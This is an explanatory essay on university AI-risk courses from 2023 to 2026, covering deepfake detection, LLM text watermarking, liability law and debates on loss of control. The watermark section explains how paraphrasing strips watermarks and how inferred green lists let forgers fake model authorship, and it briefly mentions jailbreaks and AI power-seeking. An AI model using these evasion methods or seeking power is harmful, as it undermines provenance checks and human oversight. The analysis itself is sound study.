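They reported the results as AUC, the area under the curve. This is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The average in testing was 0.84 with a shared classifier and 0.87 with a separate classifier for each person. On the internet fakes, the scores were only 0.70 and 0.71 with the shared classifier, and 0.76 and 0.77 with separate ones. These figures are called accuracy in the post and sometimes in the paper, but an AUC of 0.84 doesn't mean that the detector is right 84% of the time.

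Three fakes are also very few for judging how well the method would work online. The method fails when long hair covers the ears, large head movements disrupt it, and the researchers had to correct the ear tracking by hand four or five times per video. The students noticed the problem with hidden ears themselves, and one group suggested that a forger could look for an actor whose features are closer to the target's.

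The class also tried to pick the real Tom Cruise from three pictures. Most chose the second, a few chose the first, and nobody chose the third. The first was real, and the other two came from a TikTok user who makes deepfakes. Some students had found the real picture's foggy background less convincing than the second's.

Agarwal and Farid had compared the real Cruise's ears with those in the same TikTok user's videos, because a face swap leaves the actor's own ears in place. Twelve pictures of the real Cruise differed from a reference picture by 0.19 to 0.37 on their scale, while two pictures from the deepfakes differed by 0.51 and 0.58. The method worked where the students' intuition failed, but it needs a reliable picture of the real person's ear.

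The students then examined two fake videos. They noticed that the speaker in the first did not blink for over six seconds, which the post calls "impossible" because people at rest blink 0.283 times a second on average. That rate doesn't support the claim. It gives an average of 1.7 blinks in six seconds, and if blinks occur independently at a constant rate (a Poisson model), the chance of none is e^−1.7, or about 18%. Under this model, a minute of genuine video would contain about three gaps that long.

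Real blinking isn't that regular, and the rate depends on what people are doing. *Event-Based Face Detection and Tracking Using the Dynamics of Eye Blinks* gives averages of 26 blinks a minute in conversation, 17 at rest and 4.5 when reading. At those rates, the chance of a six-second gap is about 7% in conversation and 64% for someone reading, perhaps from a teleprompter. Rates also vary widely between people, and participants in *Attentional Modulation of Eye Blinking Is Altered by Sex, Age, and Task Structure* blinked between 0.2 and 59 times a minute.

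Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) also give the 0.283 figure in *In Ictu Oculi*, where they call a six-second gap without a blink in a fake video "abnormal". That is milder than "impossible" but still too strong for a single gap. Their better reason for looking at blinking was that few training photos showed closed eyes, so faces in early deepfakes rarely blinked.

The second video had a better clue. The speaker's lips did not close for the sounds m, b and p, which people can't pronounce properly with an open mouth. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal et al., 2020) describes a detector based on this mismatch. But the mismatch appears only occasionally, so a video that passes the test may still be fake.

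### Green words and red words

In week 11 the class considered marking AI output as a model produces it. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in text or images that software can later recognise. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to add one to text by slightly changing how a model chooses words.

Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then slightly raises the scores of all the green tokens, and the model chooses as usual. The text looks ordinary to a reader but contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can recreate them and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The split is random, and the model's probabilities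 are used only afterwards, although the post by Shahid, Gihlstorf and colleagues gives the impression that they determine the lists.

The detector calculates how far the count is from what chance predicts:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In a 200-token text with half the vocabulary green, someone who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 140, z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. The chance of a score that high without a watermark is less than one in 100 million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts that score above 4, which would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. In their test on 200-token texts, that threshold caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones.

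Most of the texts the detector missed were predictable. After "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama", whichever list it is on, and a standard line of program code leaves almost no choice of tokens. Favouring green tokens more strongly would make such text worse. Repeated phrases can also cause false alarms because the same pair of words always gets the same colour, so the researchers recommend counting each pair only once.

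Small edits don't remove the watermark. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens out of 1,000, at most 400 can turn red, and z is still about 6.3. Rewriting the whole text is much more effective. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues had another model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times. With false alarms fixed at 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters thought about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

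Sadasivan and colleagues also worked out much of the secret green lists by studying a model's output, then used them to write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model. The students had asked who should have access to a detection tool. The attack shows that keeping the rule secret isn't enough to prevent forgery. One student wondered why such text should count as human when its writer relies on feedback from the model. That is a fair question about the label, but the harm is the same either way, because the forger can make a company's model appear to have written something offensive.

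### The limit on detection

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a more general limit, which applies to any detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC above. TV, total variation distance, is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a person's text is in the set and the probability that a model's text is. It is 0 if the two write in exactly the same way and 1 if they never produce the same text. At any setting, the share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV, and adding up this limit over all settings gives the formula. When TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, which would be a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating.

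The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models improve. Their estimates fell for larger versions of GPT-2, but they had to reduce the vocabulary to five groups of tokens to make the calculation feasible. A watermark deliberately raises TV, so the limit for watermarked text can be close to 1. The case against watermarks therefore depends more on paraphrasing and forgery than on the formula.

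The limit also loosens with more text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that TV approaches 1 as a detector sees more samples from the same source, as long as the two sources differ at all. For example, if TV is 0.2 for one text, it is at least 0.87 for 100 independent texts. An ideal detector could then do well, though it would need to know exactly how people and the model write. It may therefore be feasible to judge an account that posts hundreds of times, even though judging a single essay remains hard.

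This fits the answer the class reached on its own. Students asked whether it matters that a machine wrote a piece of misinformation, since the important thing is to mark it as false. They then thought of AI tools that write and publish books, and decided that volume may matter more than any single text because human authors can't keep up. They were right that a false claim is no better when a human wrote it. Who or what wrote a text matters more when the content is true, as with a student's essay, or when developers want to keep machine-written text out of training data.

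Watermarking has since moved into products and law. Google added a text watermark to its Gemini chatbot in 2024. The European Union's AI Act, adopted that year, requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way as far as is technically feasible. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in file data since September 2025. Researchers are still working on the weaknesses the class discussed, and *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) cites designs meant to survive rewording or resist forgery. Watermarks can't help identify output from a model that doesn't add them, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave them out.

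### Trust in real images

The students' second class that week covered a different use of watermarks, proving who owns an image model. The owner trains the model to produce a particular image in response to a secret trigger word, and can later test whether a suspected copy does the same. This may expose a stolen model, but it doesn't show whether a picture in the news is real.

The week 7 post ends by saying that perhaps the biggest threat from better and easier fakes is that people will lose confidence in all images and assume that everything they see is fake. The post doesn't attribute this to Evans. Agarwal and Farid had also warned of a general loss of trust in what people see and hear online. The Tom Cruise poll was a small example, since most of the class had rejected the real photograph.

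Better detectors would only partly solve this problem, because a good fake could still pass every test. Agarwal and Farid describe another approach, in which a camera app cryptographically signs each picture when taking it, so that anyone can later check whether it has been altered. But this doesn't help verify the many genuine pictures that people took without such an app.

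## Regulation, liability and Evans's later courses, from late 2023 to 2026

In week 13, Evans led a class that compared AI with other dangerous technologies to explore what governments could do about it. His short published note on the class links to his slides and an earlier talk.

The slides included excerpts from Evans's 2018 talk, *Mutually Assured Destruction and the Impending AI Apocalypse*. The title is weak evidence that he expected an apocalypse, because he admits in the talk that he gave a security workshop the title and abstract and then couldn't work out a talk to match them. The abstract is about arms races in which attackers and defenders both exploit a new technology. In it, Evans worries about AI in the hands of "malicious individuals and powerful organizations", and doesn't mention machines with goals of their own.

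After one group compared AI to tobacco, Evans pointed the class to a talk at Google in which he had made a similar comparison. This was probably his 2019 talk on privacy in federated learning, which trains a shared model while people's data stays on their own devices. *David Evans' Talks* lists it with the subtitle "the Dragon who owns the Room".

A discussion question for the following week was whether an international body or agreement could regulate AI on the model of nuclear weapons. The tobacco and nuclear comparisons lead to different policies. Tobacco harms people through ordinary, legal use, and governments respond with taxes, warnings, age limits and lawsuits. They control nuclear weapons mainly by restricting who can get the materials. Tobacco is the better comparison if AI's main danger is everyday harm to many users, and nuclear weapons are the better one if it is a rare disaster.

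### Ethics and loss of control

On 29 November the students discussed the paper by Shneiderman, who wants AI to improve what people can do and keep them in charge. He says engineers should build reliable systems, managers should make safety a priority, and outside bodies should check the results. These bodies could be governments, accounting firms, insurers, non-governmental organisations or professional and research institutions. The students compared an AI system's logs to an aircraft's flight data recorder. A company can use logs and tests to support a claim that its product is safe.

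They then acted out the roles for an AI system that diagnoses skin cancer. The ethics team worried about skin colour in the training images. The hospital managers wanted staff to report missed diagnoses, and to decide for themselves how certain the system must be before anyone relied on it. The oversight committee wanted to check the data for bias at every stage and to protect patients' privacy.

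This approach suits medical software, because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually and the hospital can learn from it. It is less useful against the danger described in the other required reading, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that this could even end in human extinction. Because nobody could learn from such a disaster afterwards, they wanted precautions in advance, such as a register of the most advanced systems, protection for whistleblowers, and public commitments by companies to take specific steps if a model shows a specific dangerous ability.

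Three student teams responded to the warning. The first team thought nobody could rule out such an outcome, but expected the risk to come mainly from people with bad intentions. The second said AI malice would not be humanity's downfall and worried more about misuse. The third team thought loss of control was in some sense already happening, since a single prompt could defeat a model's safeguards. It also mentioned speculation about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project, but suspected that people overstated the danger of AI seeking power.

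None of these answers really addresses the argument. The power-seeking that Ngo and colleagues described in the week 2 reading does not require malice, and a person who jailbreaks a model is still in control.

The University of Virginia summary of the semester draws no conclusions, and doesn't record what Korinek and the class discussed in week 6.

### Courses in 2024 and 2025

In spring 2024 Yanjun Qi, another computer scientist at Virginia, taught a course that covered some of the same topics as the seminar, though this doesn't show that one led to the other. *2024 Spring UVa CS Machine Learning Lectures Organized by Given Order* (2024) lists 28 sessions on LLMs and other foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Copyright, privacy and fairness each had a session, whereas Evans's students had discussed copyright and privacy together in one exercise.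 According to Qi's index, *FMRisk*, the class covered privacy on 20 February, fairness on 22 February and toxic output on 27 February.

Qi's course also spent more time on measurement. One session covered *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a project that tested 30 models from 12 organisations for accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, bias and toxicity. More accurate models tended to be fairer, but the most accurate model wasn't always the fairest. Evans's students had mostly tested models with a few prompts of their own, which can reveal a fault but not how common it is.

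In autumn 2025, Evans taught a course on law and artificial intelligence jointly with a law school class led by Thomas Nachbar. The course gave much more attention to law than the 2023 seminar had, and its topics included fairness and privacy. The two groups shared most of the early readings, but the computing students also read an introduction to legal systems, covering material the law students already knew. The computing students had an early homework assignment on using LLMs.

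### The 2026 course on AI and humanity

Evans's spring 2026 course was broader still. In *Syllabus*, Evans describes its focus as understanding and reducing both unintended harms from AI and deliberate abuses of it. He expected to cover fairness, privacy, copyright, robustness, safety, economic disruption and "cultural diminishment". Unlike the seminar, it was open to anyone who had passed a class in data structures and algorithms, and Evans told students to expect philosophy, legal documents and opinionated blog posts. He had taught a similar seminar in 2018 for students with no computing background.

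Students still led classes and wrote public posts, and according to *Class Blogs*, Evans reviewed each post before publication, as he had in 2023. He added a team to present the news, a midterm exam, and a project worth 40% of the grade. He no longer encouraged students to use AI tools in general. The rules varied by assignment, and students had to do some assignments alone with limited resources. An undergraduate course with quizzes and an exam has to test what each student knows, so the change does not necessarily mean that Evans had become less keen on the tools.

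The readings included many more predictions. On 20 January, as Ramaka, Pavuloori and colleagues (2026) record, the class discussed *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Two days later it compared *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, with *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. The class generally found *AI as Normal Technology* more realistic, according to *Class 4* by Hossain, Chen and colleagues. AI has advanced quickly since that discussion, but better models alone don't refute the case for gradual change, which depends largely on how slowly people and institutions adopt a technology.

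In March the class turned to war. The *readings for week 8* include a chapter on autonomous weapons from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Evans mistakenly writes in a note that the Biden administration requested the report, but Congress created the commission in 2018. The other main reading was *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that banning dangerous technologies wouldn't work, because the same knowledge has both useful and harmful applications. *Class 15*, by Ramaka, Pavuloori and colleagues (2026), covers the essay alongside news of an agreement between OpenAI and the US Department of War.

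### Who is the developer?

Evans's clearest statement of his views in 2026 concerns liability. On 24 February, a student team presented Ohio House Bill 524, which would fine AI companies up to $50,000 if their models generated suggestions that people harm themselves or others. The money would go to the national suicide and crisis line. The team then asked whether developers should be legally responsible for how people use their models.

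In *Class 12*, Bernas, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2026) report that the students compared AI with guns and cars. The students said that gun makers aren't liable for crimes committed with guns, while car makers are often liable for crashes, even when the driver is largely at fault. In fact, a 2005 federal law protects American gun makers from most such lawsuits, though not all, and car makers generally pay only if a defect caused the crash or made the injuries worse. It is hard to say what counts as a defect in a chatbot. One suggestion was to require companies to follow established best practices and build in sufficient safeguards, and to hold users responsible for any harm beyond that.

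In a response included in the post, Evans pointed out that "developer" is not well defined. The term could mean whoever trains the model, deploys it, builds a web interface for it or sells the service to customers. He also asked whether a company that offers a model through an interface it controls has the same responsibility as one that releases the weights for others to modify and deploy.

The two companies differ in what they can do about harm. A company that runs its own service can filter replies and close accounts, but once it has released the weights, it can do neither for copies that other people run. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that policies work better the more precisely they identify the harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it. By that test, a law that simply makes "the developer" responsible could miss the company that can prevent the harm.

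Evans called liability for AI tools, and for software in general, "still quite murky". He said courts have made very few substantial judgments against software vendors, even where the software clearly caused harm and the vendor had ignored well-established best practices. This is a problem for the students' proposal, because a duty to follow best practices has little effect if courts rarely enforce it. Evans noted that many cases over self-harm were pending against AI companies, so this could change.

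He did not think new regulations were necessary to make vendors liable. They could clarify some issues, but they could also give a vendor that followed them a defence if its product hurt someone. If complying with a weak rule is enough to defeat a lawsuit, the rule could leave an injured person worse off than no rule.

The students wanted broad federal guidelines with more specific rules in each state. Evans agreed that differing state laws were a valid concern, but said the current federal government was not very effective at passing laws. States also copy one another's laws. California passed a privacy law inspired by the European Union's data protection rules, and other states, including Virginia, followed.

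Finally, he raised a conflict between safety and privacy. Before a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI had seen warning signs in the attacker's conversations with its chatbot, but decided against alerting the police. Evans asked whether companies should keep conversations private and when they could report them. The post doesn't give an answer from him.

Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and an automatic filter flags that person along with one in every thousand harmless users. If the company reported everyone the filter flagged, the police would receive about 1,000 false reports for each real one. Employees could check the reports first, but only by reading private conversations. In the Canadian case, the company already had the evidence, and the problem was deciding how serious evidence had to be before the company reported it.

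### *The Adolescence of Technology*

The main reading that day was the first part of a more worried January 2026 essay by Amodei. According to Bernas and colleagues, Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses and argues that humanity is entering a dangerous adolescence, in which its abilities grow faster than its safeguards. He rejects "doomerism" and prefers narrow, "surgical" interventions to broad regulation.

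On autonomy, Amodei argues that AI doesn't inherently seek power, but that models are unpredictable and it is hard to confirm that they are aligned, so he treats misbehaviour as a matter of probability. His remedies include monitoring, legislation, openness between companies, and training models to have a predictable character, as Anthropic tries to do with a written constitution for its model Claude. On misuse, he argues that an LLM gives a would-be attacker more help than a search engine does, for example with biological weapons. Evans had said the opposite about bomb instructions in 2023. The post includes no reply from Evans to this part of the essay.

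Some students thought Amodei was guilty of the sensationalism he criticises, since he and many Anthropic employees had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many others thought he understated the most disruptive implications of his own beliefs, including job losses, and doubted that he could be so sure humans would stay in control. They suspected a milder tone helped him keep his public influence. In his defence, students said he at least offered workable alternatives, while doomers only wanted to shut everything down.

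The first complaint is weaker, because a person can consistently believe that AI might cause extinction and that exaggerated claims about it do harm. The second is harder to answer, because Amodei himself assumes that nobody can yet confirm what a model will do.

The students also disagreed with the idea that "maybe we should just stop", because less careful companies would then move ahead. But they doubted that companies would keep voluntary promises, and thought governments would probably have to make safety rules compulsory. Anthropic provided an example later the same day when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' abilities.

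Evans presented the news at the next class. Lifland, Thodupunuri and colleagues write that Anthropic was removing its commitment to pause development if its models reached a certain level of risk. The company believed that others would not pause responsibly, so stopping alone would only hurt the world. The students had used the same reasoning against stopping, and it explains why they were right to distrust voluntary promises. A law could remove the problem among the companies it covers, but not among their foreign competitors.

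### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2026 Evans asked who the developer was and who should be liable, much as he had asked in 2023 who the attacker was and who would be hurt. Both times he wanted the class to identify the people involved before judging the danger, so he seems to have been applying the same approach to law rather than changing his mind.

In 2023, Evans said that the threats in the red teaming papers mostly had no real victims, whereas the lawsuits and the shooting he mentioned in 2026 involved real deaths. The two remarks are compatible, since the earlier one was about examples in particular papers and he had added that real threats might arrive soon. The self-harm cases are also a different kind of problem, because the person harmed is the chatbot's user.

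Evans's concern about privacy also predated the seminar. He lists talks from 2020 to early 2023 on what machine learning models reveal about people. In 2023 he imagined an outsider stealing someone's email, and in 2026 he asked what a company should do with conversations it already holds. The same list includes talks on the future of jobs in 2019 and 2022, so the economic topics in the 2026 course reflect an existing interest as well as a broader group of students.

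Evans didn't mention alignment or superintelligence in his remarks of 24 February, which followed the news item on Ohio's bill, not the discussion of Amodei's essay. The remarks therefore aren't evidence of whether he had become more or less worried about those risks. The most likely real development is his interest in liability, since he had just spent a term teaching with a law professor. But he doesn't discuss liability in the 2023 remarks attributed to him by name, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with this one.
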